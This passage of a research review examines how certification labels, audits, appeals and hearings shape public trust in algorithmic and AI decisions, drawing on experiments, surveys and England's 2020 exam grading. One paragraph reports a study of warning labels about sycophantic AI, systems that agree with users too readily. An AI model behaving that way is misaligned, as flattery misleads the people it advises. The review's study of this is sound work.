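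The researchers recruited the first two samples through social media and direct messages, and most participants lived in Germany and were in their twenties. The third sample was much larger and matched the British population on gender, age and ethnicity, so its results are more reliable. The label worked about equally well for important and minor uses, but the gains in the Swiss survey were somewhat larger for important uses.

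The third experiment's comparison still favoured the label, because participants who saw an unlabelled system read that it had "not received a certification label", which they may have taken as a warning. Part of the difference could therefore come from lower trust in the unlabelled system rather than higher trust in the labelled one.

Labels also affected how people judged other systems. Each participant in the third experiment rated two systems, and the second never had a label. Those whose first system had a label rated the second one's competence 0.30 points lower than people who had seen no label, and were less inclined to use it. A city that certifies its programs one at a time might make claimants more suspicious of the programs still waiting for an audit.

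The label raised ratings of goodwill and integrity about as much as ratings of competence. One of the statements was "MyJob cares about my well-being", which auditors would struggle to certify. People may therefore take a label as a general good sign, and not only as evidence that a system makes few mistakes. But the experiments can't show that labels have an effect independent of perceived accuracy, because ratings of competence also rose.

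De Almeida and colleagues treat intention to use as a measure of acceptance. But MyJob didn't turn anyone down in these experiments, so the results don't show whether a label makes a refusal easier to accept.

### Experiments in which labels made no difference

In *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found in an online experiment that seals on AI systems generally did not affect trust, but trust rose among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

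Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, also found no effect. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to let an adviser invest. For some, the adviser was a program with no stated quality checks. For others, it was a program with a certificate from TÜV, an inspection body that Germans know for checking cars, or one with a computer-checked mathematical proof that it functioned correctly. The rest had a human adviser with a professional certificate. The averages were:

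| | Program, no checks | Program, certified | Program, formally proven | Human, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust (1 to 5)** | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| **Amount invested** | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |

The differences between the three programs were not statistically significant. Given how much the ratings varied, certification is unlikely to have raised trust by more than about 0.1 points, or an eighth of a standard deviation. In de Almeida and colleagues' largest experiment, the label raised trust in the program's competence by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

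The studies' results may differ because participants read different descriptions of the certificate. Tausch and colleagues told participants that certification did not ensure that the program functioned correctly. De Almeida and colleagues included no such caveat and told theirs that a panel of experts had verified that the system met criteria for trustworthy AI. If the caveat made the difference, labels raise trust partly because people mistakenly assume that auditors have checked accuracy, and the effect depends on perceived accuracy after all. An experiment could test this by showing everyone the same label and adding the caveat for half.

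Tausch and colleagues also discuss a theory that labels help only when trust is below a certain level. The theory explains this conflict less well, because average trust without a label was just above the midpoint of the scale in both experiments.

Later in the experiment, participants learned that their investments had either gained 10 per cent a year for five years or lost 3 per cent a year. This news changed their trust substantially. As in the Swedish experiments on public decisions, the outcome mattered much more than the procedure.

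Certification might even make people react worse to a bad outcome. OwnYourAI, a vendor, summarises research in which people lost more trust in unreliable AI systems when the systems were certified, because they had expected more of them. A vendor's summary is weak evidence, but the finding fits Folger's theory that people resent a loss more when they can easily imagine a better result. A claimant who saw the label before a mistaken refusal might feel that the city had misled her.

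### What a label can tell the claimant

Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, whose worries about AI mostly concerned personal data. The label addressed these worries fairly well. The housing claimant could learn from it that the office encrypts her payslips and takes responsibility for how it handles them.

The label doesn't show how often the program is wrong. Its reliability criteria cover matters such as keeping the service running, so a program could meet them while making many mistakes. One interviewee suggested a criterion based on whether an AI had been correct 99 per cent of the time or only 80 per cent. Some interviewees worried that a label with no accuracy figures would encourage "blind trust". In the survey, 55 per cent of respondents said the label addressed their concerns about AI.

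People may also misunderstand what the auditors checked. Eleven of the 12 interviewees thought the security criteria matched what they had in mind, but only two thought the same of "fair user interaction". The auditors took this to include equal treatment and no price discrimination based on personal data. A claimant might think it means the office will listen to her, or won't refuse people in need.

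The absence of a label is even harder to interpret, because the product may have failed an audit or never had one. Grades or warnings would tell people more. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a 2026 experiment with 2,610 participants, tested warnings about an AI system's tendency to agree with its users too readily, or about the effects of that tendency. The warnings lowered trust in the system's morals and performance by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did little to reduce its influence on the people it advised. Labels may therefore change what people say about a system more than how they respond to it.

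### Who people want to do the checking

When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award labels for AI, 49 per cent of participants named the government, 37 per cent a non-governmental organisation and 5 per cent a company. The interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the organisations they examine.

Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, tested this preference with 404 people who matched the British population on gender, age and ethnicity. Each participant considered only one kind of certifier and rated how far they would approve of it certifying AI for eight kinds of decision. All the certifiers were to apply the same international standards. Average approval from 1 to 7 was:

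| Certifier | Approval |
|---|---|
| **Government** | 4.79 |
| **NGO** | 4.47 |
| **Commercial outside firm** | 4.19 |
| **The company itself** | 4.17 |

The government and the NGO together averaged 4.63, compared with 4.18 for the two profit-making options. This difference of 0.45 points is modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations. The preference for government is still notable because Blösser and Weihrauch chose Britain for its low trust in government.

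People approved of certification by an outside firm no more than they approved of a company certifying itself. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference, or may have thought that a company certifying itself had good internal controls. People may also suspect that any business, including an auditor, will put profit first.

The preference for government certifiers was clear for decisions about health and public safety, but approval did not differ significantly between certifiers for financial decisions or for the allocation of social housing and pensions. The housing claimant may therefore care less about who certifies the program than one would expect from the overall averages. If a city department certifies a city program, she may not regard the department as independent.

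People may trust an institution in one role but not in another. Blösser and Weihrauch cite a survey of 2,000 Americans, by Zhang and Dafoe, in which university researchers and the US military were the most trusted to develop AI, ahead of technology companies and NGOs. The government was the least trusted. This doesn't contradict the British result, because building AI and checking it are different jobs, but it means a poll about one can't replace a poll about the other.

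### Support for oversight and acceptance of decisions

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 2,000 American adults from March and April 2025. On a 10-point scale, respondents rated how important it was that the most capable AI systems be "monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". Forty-eight per cent chose 10, and 78 per cent chose 6 or higher.

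Oversight by a "responsible entity" is hard to object to, and the question mentions no cost or delay. The most common answer to a second question, about whom people "would trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret this answer as having no opinion, but it could equally mean that respondents trusted none of the options, which included the US government, private firms and a foreign government. More than half of those who chose an institution picked either a multinational partnership or a government-business partnership.

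The second question concerns who should run AI systems, not who should audit them. Neither question shows whether an audit would make anyone more willing to accept a decision. A person can want safety checks on AI and still resent being refused by a program that has passed them all. The survey also covered the most capable systems, those that "rival or exceed human levels of capability", so respondents were probably not thinking of a housing benefit program.

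People are also poor at predicting how much a label will affect them. In the Swiss survey, 71 per cent said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it had a label, but average trust rose by less than 10 points out of 100. Tausch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 71 per cent of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. In their own experiment, certification did not significantly change how much people invested.

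Martin and Waldman's company surveys come closer to measuring how an audit affects people's views of a decision. In those surveys, an audit changed legitimacy ratings only slightly, and sometimes lowered them. People can therefore overwhelmingly support oversight even if audits have almost no effect on whether they regard a particular decision as legitimate.

### Auditing the companies that build the most capable AI

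Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to have independent audits every year from 2028. Illinois is the first US state to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for audits of this kind in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Outsiders can't judge whether a frontier developer is careful, because much of the relevant information is confidential and takes expertise to interpret. They also have good reason to doubt what the company says about itself, since the company makes money by releasing products quickly. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that independent experts examine confidential records, test the systems, interview staff and publish conclusions that others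 can rely on. They think this would give even people who strongly distrust AI companies justified confidence in how those companies develop AI.

Researchers have proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible. They recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

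The evidence on certifiers supports the claim that people don't want companies to check themselves. It gives less support to the proposed alternative, which relies mainly on private auditors, some of them for-profit, because British participants rated a commercial certifier almost exactly the same as a company certifying itself. Brundage and colleagues want governments to set minimum standards and supervise the auditors, which might win over people who prefer a public certifier. Blösser and Weihrauch did not test a private auditor under public supervision, so it is unclear whether people would see that arrangement as more like a government or more like a firm.

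Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they call for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. The Swiss interviewees asked for something similar. But these safeguards could affect a citizen's view of a company only if she had heard of them and believed in them.

Brundage and colleagues note that many people believe financial audits guarantee the absence of fraud, although auditors promise much less. They want reports to state clearly how much assurance each audit provides. If it was the caveat that cancelled the certificate's effect in the robo-adviser experiment, such statements could reduce the trust that audits produce. That would not count against the proposal, which aims for justified confidence, but it would disappoint companies that hoped an audit would make them popular.

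Frontier audits are also remote from the decisions that affect people directly. Brundage and colleagues focus on deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. They leave out organisations that only use other companies' models, and say that particular uses need their own checks. The housing office might build its program on a model from a developer that has passed every audit. The claimant could then learn that the developer protects its model from theft, but not whether the office counted her lodger's income correctly.

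The strongest argument for frontier audits is that they could prevent serious harm, whether or not the public notices them. The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, so researchers still have time to study their effect on public trust by measuring trust in the developers beforehand and asking the same people again once they have had a chance to hear the results.

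## Whether procedure still matters once accuracy and outcome are known

People who read about an appeal or an audit may assume that it reduces mistakes, and they rarely know how many mistakes there are. In several experiments, researchers told participants how often a program was right, or what the outcome was, and also varied the procedure. Accuracy and outcome usually mattered more to participants than procedure did. How much more depended on which procedure the researchers tested, and on whether they asked participants which system they preferred or how fair a system was.

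### What an official is worth in accuracy

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, report a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in the UK. Participants compared five pairs of systems for deciding work visas, then five pairs for residents' parking permits. Half of them read that the council had little discretion over parking permits, which depended on where people lived. The other half read that it had a lot, because permits depended on need and caring responsibilities. The systems' features varied at random. Each of these features raised the chance that participants chose a system by the following number of percentage points:

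| | Visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm right 99% of the time, not 80%** | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| **Cost of £10 per application, not £100** | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| **Appeal possible** | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| **Details of the algorithm available** | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| **Official makes 75% of the decision, not 0%** | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Human involvement mattered least in most of these comparisons. In the parking task with much discretion, giving the official a 75 per cent share in the decision had no statistically significant effect, and people slightly preferred to limit that share to 25 per cent. They may have worried about favouritism when officials judge who needs a parking space.

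The visa figures show how much accuracy people would give up for more human involvement. The official's share rose in three steps of 25 percentage points, and accuracy rose by 19 points in all:

one point of accuracy: 18 ÷ 19 = 0.95

one step of human involvement: 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33

1.33 ÷ 0.95 = 1.4

Handing another quarter of the decision to an official was therefore worth about 1.4 points of accuracy. Given the margin of error on the human involvement estimate, the value could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.1 points. By the same calculation, the possibility of an appeal was worth about 9.5 points of accuracy for visas and 14 for parking permits with little discretion. In the other parking task, it was worth slightly more than the full increase in accuracy from 80 to 99 per cent.

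Horvath and colleagues rightly stress that accuracy and cost outweighed human involvement, but their estimates also show that people care a good deal about appeals. The weak effect of human involvement therefore does not show that procedure in general hardly matters.

The experiment may also understate the value of human involvement, because no version removed the official altogether. Even when the algorithm made 100 per cent of the decision, participants read that "an administrator processes the application". It is also hard to picture what an official who makes 25 per cent of a decision does.

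If people wanted officials involved only to correct the algorithm's mistakes, they should have cared much less about that involvement when the algorithm was right 99 per cent of the time. Horvath and colleagues found little sign of such a drop, but human involvement had so small an effect that their test could easily have missed one. They did not report the same test for appeals, which had a larger effect and so would have made the test more informative.

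### Better predictions or more scrutiny

In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception*, König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022) asked more than 3,000 people in Germany to choose between programs that predict burglaries or skin cancer, with the option of having no program. The programs differed in cost, whether stakeholders had a say in the design, and who could examine how they worked: only the company that built them, the organisation using them, or independent experts who tested them thoroughly. Accuracy meant the true positive rate, the share of all burglaries or cancers that the program correctly predicted.

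Participants who saw programs that predicted 5, 10 or 15 per cent of cases valued independent testing about as much as an increase of 4 percentage points in the share of cases predicted. Those who saw programs that predicted 85, 90 or 95 per cent valued it about as much as an increase of 6 points. König and colleagues conclude that people will trade away transparency and stakeholder involvement for small gains in effectiveness.

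These gains aren't necessarily small. A burglary program that improves from 5 to 9 per cent predicts 80 per cent more burglaries. A cancer program that improves from 85 to 91 per cent misses 9 cancers in every 100 instead of 15. Someone who would give up independent testing only for a gain that large values the testing quite highly.

Participants also didn't seem to know what a good true positive rate would be. Those who saw programs that missed most cases were no more inclined to reject them than those who saw programs that caught nearly all. They probably compared the numbers in front of them, so the rate at which they traded accuracy for procedure depended partly on which numbers the researchers chose. The 1.4 points in the British experiment likewise apply to algorithms that are right between 80 and 99 per cent of the time, and the figure could be quite different for one that is right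 half the time.

The true positive rate also ignores false alarms, so a program could predict every burglary by flagging every street. Participants considered a program that might protect them from burglars or cancer. Someone the police keep stopping because he lives on a flagged street might care more about who had tested the program. König and colleagues acknowledge that people harmed by an algorithm may put more weight on transparency.

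Participants valued having independent experts test the program no more than having the police understand only its general logic. This result and the small effects of audits in Martin and Waldman's surveys suggest that people want someone to examine the program but care little how thorough the examination is.

### Preferring a system and thinking it fair

Horvath and colleagues also asked participants to rate how fair each permit system was. The same features raised the estimated chance that people saw a system as fairer by these numbers of percentage points:

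| | Visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm right 99% of the time, not 80%** | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| **Cost of £10 per application, not £100** | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| **Appeal possible** | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| **Details of the algorithm available** | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| **Official makes 75% of the decision, not 0%** | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the effects on fairness ratings are smaller than those on choices, partly because participants had to choose one system from each pair but could rate both as fair. The relative importance of the features also changed. Cost mattered most when participants chose a parking system, but it mattered no more to fairness than an appeal did. In both parking tasks, an appeal contributed about as much to fairness as 19 points of accuracy.

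A low price is a good reason to choose a parking scheme, but it doesn't give the council any more right to refuse a permit. The fairness ratings probably reflect perceived legitimacy better than the choices do, so the choices likely understate how much procedure contributes to it.

Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, also found that what matters most to people depends on what they are asked to judge. They showed each of 1,213 American adults five proposals for using an algorithm in a government program, varying nine features at random. Participants judged whether each proposal was acceptable, fair and efficient. Accuracy most affected their judgments of efficiency, while the policy area most affected their judgments of fairness and acceptability. People found algorithms more acceptable when the government gave notice, explained decisions, offered a hearing and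 kept a person involved.

Nearly all of these procedures deal with one person's case. They all increased acceptability while the algorithm's accuracy varied separately. However, the participants were judging proposals, and a proposal with a hearing sounds better than one without. Approving such a proposal is different from accepting the result after a hearing in which you lost your claim.

### Fewer mistakes or equal mistakes

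In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) ran a much larger conjoint experiment, with about 9,000 Americans. Each participant compared ten pairs of decision-makers, which could be human or algorithmic. Some participants read about judges and algorithms that decide whether to jail defendants before trial, and others about bank managers and algorithms that approve loans.

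For the jail decisions, participants saw how many defendants committed a crime after a mistaken release, and how many white and minority defendants the decision-maker had jailed by mistake. Bansak and Paulson defined unfairness as the gap between the rates of mistaken jailing for the two groups. Each percentage point on these measures lowered the chance that participants chose a decision-maker by:

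- crimes after mistaken release: 1.1 points
- minority defendants jailed by mistake: 0.8 points
- white defendants jailed by mistake: 0.6 points
- gap between the two groups: 0.2 points

Eliminating a 20-point gap between the groups was therefore worth 20 × 0.2 = 4 points. Reducing both rates of mistaken jailing by 3 points was worth about the same, 3 × (0.8 + 0.6) = 4.2. The order of importance was the same for loans. Bansak and Paulson conclude that people put efficiency ahead of fairness whether a human or an algorithm decides.

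The introduction explained why the gap mattered, but participants had to calculate it themselves by subtracting one rate from the other, and some may not have done so. Participants also gave more weight to mistakes about minority defendants than to mistakes about white defendants, which could reflect a concern for fairness that the gap measure doesn't capture.

Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*. They compared algorithms that ignore characteristics such as race with algorithms that reduce differences in impact between groups. Support for the second kind fell sharply as its accuracy fell further below that of the first.

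Both studies are about fairness between groups, as computer scientists define it. A court could be fair in this sense, wrongly jailing an equal share of each group, and still never let anyone speak. People's willingness to accept unequal error rates in exchange for fewer errors doesn't show that they would also give up a hearing.

Bansak and Paulson's experiment tests one feature of procedure, whether a human or an algorithm decides. Even when performance was stated, people preferred humans on average. This preference still seems related to accuracy, because Bansak and Paulson explain in an extended abstract that it came from a large group who believed that humans perform better in the real world. A group of roughly equal size believed the opposite and tended to prefer algorithms.

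People evidently don't put aside what they already believe when a researcher gives them an accuracy figure. Participants in the robot court experiments likewise expected human judges to be more accurate, regardless of what they read in the stories. A preference that remains after researchers state the accuracy could therefore still partly reflect beliefs about accuracy.

### Passing or failing a test

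The people in these experiments chose between systems before receiving any decision about themselves. By contrast, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave 579 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a result. They said that an experimental algorithm would use each worker's record to decide who qualified for "Masters" status, which gives access to tasks that often pay better. In fact, they assigned passes and failures at random, and explained the deception afterwards.

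Before getting the result, participants read how often the algorithm made mistakes about different groups. In one version, its error rate was about 6 per cent for everyone. In the other, it was wrong about 2.6 per cent of men and 10.7 per cent of women, with similarly large differences by age and race. Participants also read how the organisation had developed the algorithm and would use it. The effects on perceived fairness, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

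| | Effect on perceived fairness |
|---|---|
| **Failing instead of passing** | −1.04* |
| **Unequal error rates instead of equal ones** | −0.40* |
| **Built by in-house computer scientists, not an outside company** | +0.13 |
| **Built by in-house computer scientists and other staff, not an outside company** | +0.20 |
| **Machine learning instead of rules written by experts** | +0.14 |
| **Details published instead of kept private** | −0.15 |
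| **Staff consider each decision instead of leaving it to the algorithm** | +0.09 |

Only the two effects with asterisks are statistically significant. A person's own result affected ratings about two and a half times as much as evidence that the algorithm treated groups unequally. All the features of development and use together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings.

People who fail might reasonably think the algorithm made a mistake, so the effect of the result could be an effect of perceived accuracy. The experiment can partly test this, because 153 participants said they expected to fail before they learned their results. Failing confirmed their own assessment, yet those who passed rated the algorithm as fairer than those who failed did. Some may have expected to fail because they distrusted the algorithm, not because they thought they deserved to. Still, people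 seem to rate an algorithm as fairer after a favourable result even when they have some reason to doubt that the result is correct.

The effect of bias depended on how the organisation developed the algorithm. Unequal error rates lowered fairness ratings by about a point, as much as failing did, when an outside company had built the algorithm, but made almost no difference when the organisation's own staff had built it. People also reacted more strongly to unequal error rates when the organisation published details about the algorithm. Wang and colleagues tested ten such combinations, so one or two of the effects may have arisen by chance, but the difference between outside and in-house developers is too large for that to be likely.

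People may see bias as an honest mistake when colleagues are responsible, but as carelessness or greed when a contractor is. That would fit Tyler's idea that people look for trustworthy motives. It would also mean that a feature can have almost no effect on average and still matter a great deal once something has gone wrong.

The fairness scale also measured perceived accuracy, because two of its six statements were that the process would lead to great hiring decisions and that it would make mistakes. A participant who thought the algorithm was inaccurate but honest would therefore have given it a lower fairness score.

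### Workers with an algorithm for a boss

King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes a field experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv in which the consequences were real, though small. They tracked more than 1,500 American workers who did paid tasks on an online platform. After a first survey, the workers could take one of two further jobs, which paid $3 and $1. Either an algorithm or a named member of staff appeared to decide who was suitable for the better-paid job. In fact, the researchers assigned both the jobs and the apparent decision-maker at random, and both jobs involved the same work.

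Workers were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the task when an algorithm had made the assignment. The researchers varied pay separately from the decision-maker, so differences in pay can't explain this. The workers cared who had made the decision even though they knew exactly what they had received. However, some may have thought that an algorithm assessed their abilities poorly, so perceived accuracy could still be part of the reason.

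Several days after the task, a seemingly unrelated employer asked the same workers whether governments should use algorithms for decisions such as granting parole and allocating food stamps. Having an algorithm as a boss did not affect their answers, whether it had given them the better job or the worse one.

Workers classified expert comments that were mostly favourable to AI, mostly unfavourable, or about fashion. Those who read about the benefits of AI became more supportive of its use in government, even if they had started out sceptical, and those who read about the risks became less supportive. The share who supported using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building rose by 12 percentage points with favourable comments and fell by 8 with unfavourable ones. The comments hardly changed views on using AI in decisions about punishing individuals, such as parole.

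A worker can therefore resent an algorithm's decision and still have no objection to algorithms in government, so opinion polls may not reliably predict how people will react to decisions about themselves. For example, a public information campaign might improve a city's poll results without making claimants any happier about being refused.

### What welfare claimants want

The housing claimant's interests differ from her neighbours' because she is the one a wrong refusal would harm. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compared claimants with other people in three studies of 3,249 participants in total. In the first two, participants considered AI programs that decided welfare claims faster than public servants but wrongly rejected more people. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant)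 to 100 (definitely the AI).

Participants valued both accuracy and speed. On average, Americans would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections to get a decision one week sooner, and British participants would accept 5 points more. Even when the AI was as fast and accurate as a public servant, British participants slightly preferred the public servant, with an average of 45.4.

In each country, claimants were nearly 6 points less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide. That gap is only about a fifth of a standard deviation, so many claimants were more willing than the average non-claimant. In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and accuracy about 9 per cent less. A city that justifies its program by shorter waiting times may therefore appeal more to taxpayers than to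 claimants.

Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. Procedure could be one of them, but the studies didn't measure what claimants cared about instead.

In a test of one procedure, some British participants read that claimants could appeal to a public servant if the AI rejected them. These participants believed that an appeal was possible, but they were not significantly more willing to let AI decide. The estimated effect was about a third of the difference between claimants and non-claimants, and even the top of its margin of error was below that difference.

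This seems to contradict the British permit experiment, in which participants valued an appeal at least as much as 9.5 points of accuracy. One explanation is that participants in the permit experiment often saw a system with an appeal next to one without, which made the missing appeal obvious. In the welfare study, each person read about an appeal in every case or in none. The welfare study also asked people to choose between an AI and a public servant. If they expected to be able to appeal against either, reading about the appeal would give them little reason to change their answer.

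Dong and colleagues also asked some participants to answer as if they belonged to the other group. The averages, in points on the scale from 0 to 100, were:

| | Claimants' willingness compared with non-claimants' | Non-claimants' error about claimants | Claimants' error about non-claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 5.9 lower | 6.4 too high | 4.8 too low |
| **United Kingdom** | 5.7 lower | 4.2 too high | 0.9 too low |

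If a non-claimant had assumed that claimants agreed with her, her guess would have been about 6 points too high. American non-claimants guessed no more accurately than that. British non-claimants were slightly more accurate, perhaps because the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Having claimed other benefits, knowing a claimant or expecting to claim in future made no detectable difference to their accuracy.

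Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than the reverse. The British study clearly supports this, since the claimants' small error could be due to chance. The American evidence is more mixed. In the first study, claimants' estimates were nearly as inaccurate as non-claimants'. In the third, claimants underestimated accuracy's importance to non-claimants by 8 points, while non-claimants overestimated its importance to claimants by about 5 points and speed's by about 8. A safer conclusion is that non-claimants consistently overestimate how willing claimants are to let AI decide. An official who has never claimed benefits probably shouldn't rely on empathy to choose an oversight procedure.

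### England's exam grades in 2020

In the summer of 2020, England replaced A-level exams, which largely determine university places, with calculated grades. The pandemic had closed schools, and the government wanted grades comparable with those of other years. The exams regulator, Ofqual, consulted the public in April and received more than 12,000 responses. It described its general approach in advance and published a long technical report on results day. There was also a way to appeal. The government and Ofqual withdrew the grades four days after pupils received them.

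The calculation worked roughly as follows:

1. Teachers estimated the grade each pupil would have achieved and ranked the pupils in each subject.
2. Ofqual worked out a set of grades for each school and subject from the school's results in recent years, adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams.
3. It gave out those grades in order of rank, ignoring the teachers' estimates except in small classes.

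Nearly 40 per cent of the calculated grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. After days of protest, pupils received the estimate or the calculated grade, whichever was higher.

One reading is that people rejected the grades because so many pupils lost out, and the way the dispute ended is good evidence for this. About 25 per cent of grades had been A or A* in 2019, compared with about 28 per cent under the calculation and 38 per cent after the reversal. Pupils can't have improved that much in a year, and the new grades were almost certainly less accurate overall than the calculated ones. Yet the public accepted them and most of the anger subsided, without a better appeal or a new consultation.

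But the calculated grades were, on average, slightly better than the previous year's. Many pupils also do worse than their teachers predict in ordinary years, and governments don't withdraw those results. So the loss alone can't explain the reaction. Pupils could compare their result with a specific better grade that a teacher had already given them, and Folger's theory predicts resentment in that situation.

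A second reading is that the grades seemed arbitrary. In an ordinary year, a disappointed pupil has at least sat the exam, but in 2020 an excellent pupil at a school with poor past results could lose a grade because of how earlier pupils had done. She had no process control, since nothing she did that summer could change the result. The exception for small classes also tended to help private schools, where the share of A and A* grades rose by more than twice as much as in comprehensive schools. These complaints were prominent at the time, and they concern the basis of the decision more than its result. The reversal also fits this reading, because pupils were then graded on their teachers' judgement of them rather than on a judgement about their school.

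The third explanation is that the appeals process was at fault. Pupils had to persuade their school to appeal for them, and they could not challenge the teacher's ranking. Two days before results day, the government promised that pupils could appeal on the basis of their mock exam marks. Ofqual published the rules for these appeals on the Saturday after results day and suspended them within hours. A pupil about to lose a university place had good reason to think that no appeal would be decided in time.

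A stronger appeals process would probably have helped pupils with unusual cases, such as one who was far better than anyone her school had taught before. It seems less likely to have saved the system. Reviewers would have had to consider hundreds of thousands of lowered grades within a few weeks, using the same method that many people objected to. The appeals against content moderation made no difference to people who objected to the system as a whole.

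The evidence best fits a combination of the first two readings. The outcome explains who was angry and why higher grades calmed them, while the arbitrariness explains why so few people could defend the losses as fair. The best way to separate the two would be to ask pupils whose calculated grade matched their teacher's estimate, and who therefore lost nothing, whether they thought the system was legitimate. Arbitrariness would be the better explanation if they objected to the system as much as the downgraded pupils did, and outcome would be the better one if they were content with it.

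## When acceptance is undeserved and when good procedure is not enough

Perceived legitimacy can differ from normative legitimacy. A housing claimant might accept a refusal because the office gave her a hearing, even though nobody at the hearing could change anything. The office didn't earn that acceptance. A social media user might reject a careful, well-explained decision because he doesn't think a company should make rules about speech. The company may have followed a good procedure and still lack the authority to decide.

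### A day in court

*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes a settlement conference in an American damages case. The lawyers had agreed on terms without their clients, but one lawyer worried that his client would refuse because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, took her into an empty courtroom and gave her the witness chair. She told her story and then agreed to the settlement.

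The settlement may have been good, and she was still free to reject it. But the robe and the witness chair made it look as if a court was weighing her evidence, when the judge only wanted her consent. MacCoun worries more broadly that authorities can use voice and respect as an easy way to reconcile people to unfair results. An insurance executive once asked him how to make customers' meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

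MacCoun cites a survey by Allan Lind and colleagues of 996 workers who had lost their jobs. Whether they sued for wrongful termination was more closely related to how the employer treated them at the end than to how much they expected to win. The researchers estimated that an employer could save $13,200 per termination by making workers feel that it had treated them honestly and respectfully. Some of that saving would come from avoiding pointless lawsuits, but some could come from workers with good claims who never sue.

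Wanting a hearing isn't itself a mistake. In the 1980s, New Jersey introduced arbitration for car accident claims of up to $15,000, hoping to relieve its courts. Instead, the share of cases the parties settled privately fell from 92 to 45 per cent, because so many people chose a hearing. Litigants most often said they wanted to tell their side of the story, which they rated as more important than winning or saving money. The arbitrators did hear the evidence and decide on the merits, so these litigants got the hearing they expected.

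A staged hearing can succeed because people overestimate their influence. MacCoun points out that in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's 1990 experiment, even students who spoke too late to change the decision felt they had more control over it than students who never spoke. Lind and colleagues warned that this mistake is even more likely when a decision-maker hides the fact that comments make no difference. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, similarly found that having a voice makes people think they will get what they want.

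MacCoun also describes experiments by Kees van den Bos and colleagues in which voice mattered less when people knew what others had received, or already knew whether they could trust the authority. People seem to judge by how they were treated when they lack better information. Housing claimants seldom see other people's results and know little about the program, so a staged hearing should work particularly well on them.

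### When people notice

Robert Folger's experiments show that giving people a voice can also backfire. *Young children are more willing to accept group decisions* (Grocke, Rossano and Tomasello, 2018) describes the earliest, in which 10-year-old boys worked for a reward that another boy, the "manager", divided. Some could tell the manager what division they wanted. When the manager gave them less than an equal share, these boys were more satisfied than boys who had no say.

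Folger and three colleagues found a limit to this effect in *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity* (1979). When participants learned that a peer also thought their pay was unfair, having a say could leave them more resentful than having none. Researchers call this the frustration effect. A claimant who loses after a hearing may blame bad luck, but if she then meets other claimants whose statements also made no difference, she could come to resent the hearing itself.

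Grocke and colleagues had 160 three- and five-year-olds play a game in which the child and two puppets chose between an equal division of stickers and one that left the child with the fewest. The puppets always picked the unequal one. Three-year-olds protested less than five-year-olds when the puppets ignored them, but they protested more when the puppets asked for their opinion and then overrode it.

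Children of both ages protested less when the puppets also gave a reason (it was one puppet's birthday) and asked them to agree. Part of this drop may be artificial, because the researchers excluded three children who kept refusing to agree. Still, asking for agreement made the children more compliant without giving them more stickers. An office that asks claimants to sign a form accepting its decision might reduce complaints in the same way.

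Adults also care whether their opinions count. *Voice Content* (Menke, 1990) reports an experiment in which 104 students thought a simulated performance appraisal was fairer when comments could affect the result. At a Dutch healthcare organisation, the social scientist Gerdien de Vries and two colleagues surveyed employees about managers who ask for opinions without intending to consider them. Employees who thought their managers did this spoke up less, and their teams had more conflict. The survey can't show which came first, so conflict may also have made employees more suspicious.

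The researchers also surveyed 14 managers, who admitted to disregarding employees' views more often than the employees suspected. The sample is small, but it suggests that many pretences go unnoticed. The risk of a backlash is therefore a poor safeguard, because an authority that expects nobody to find out can still gain from pretending to listen.

### Overseers who can't oversee

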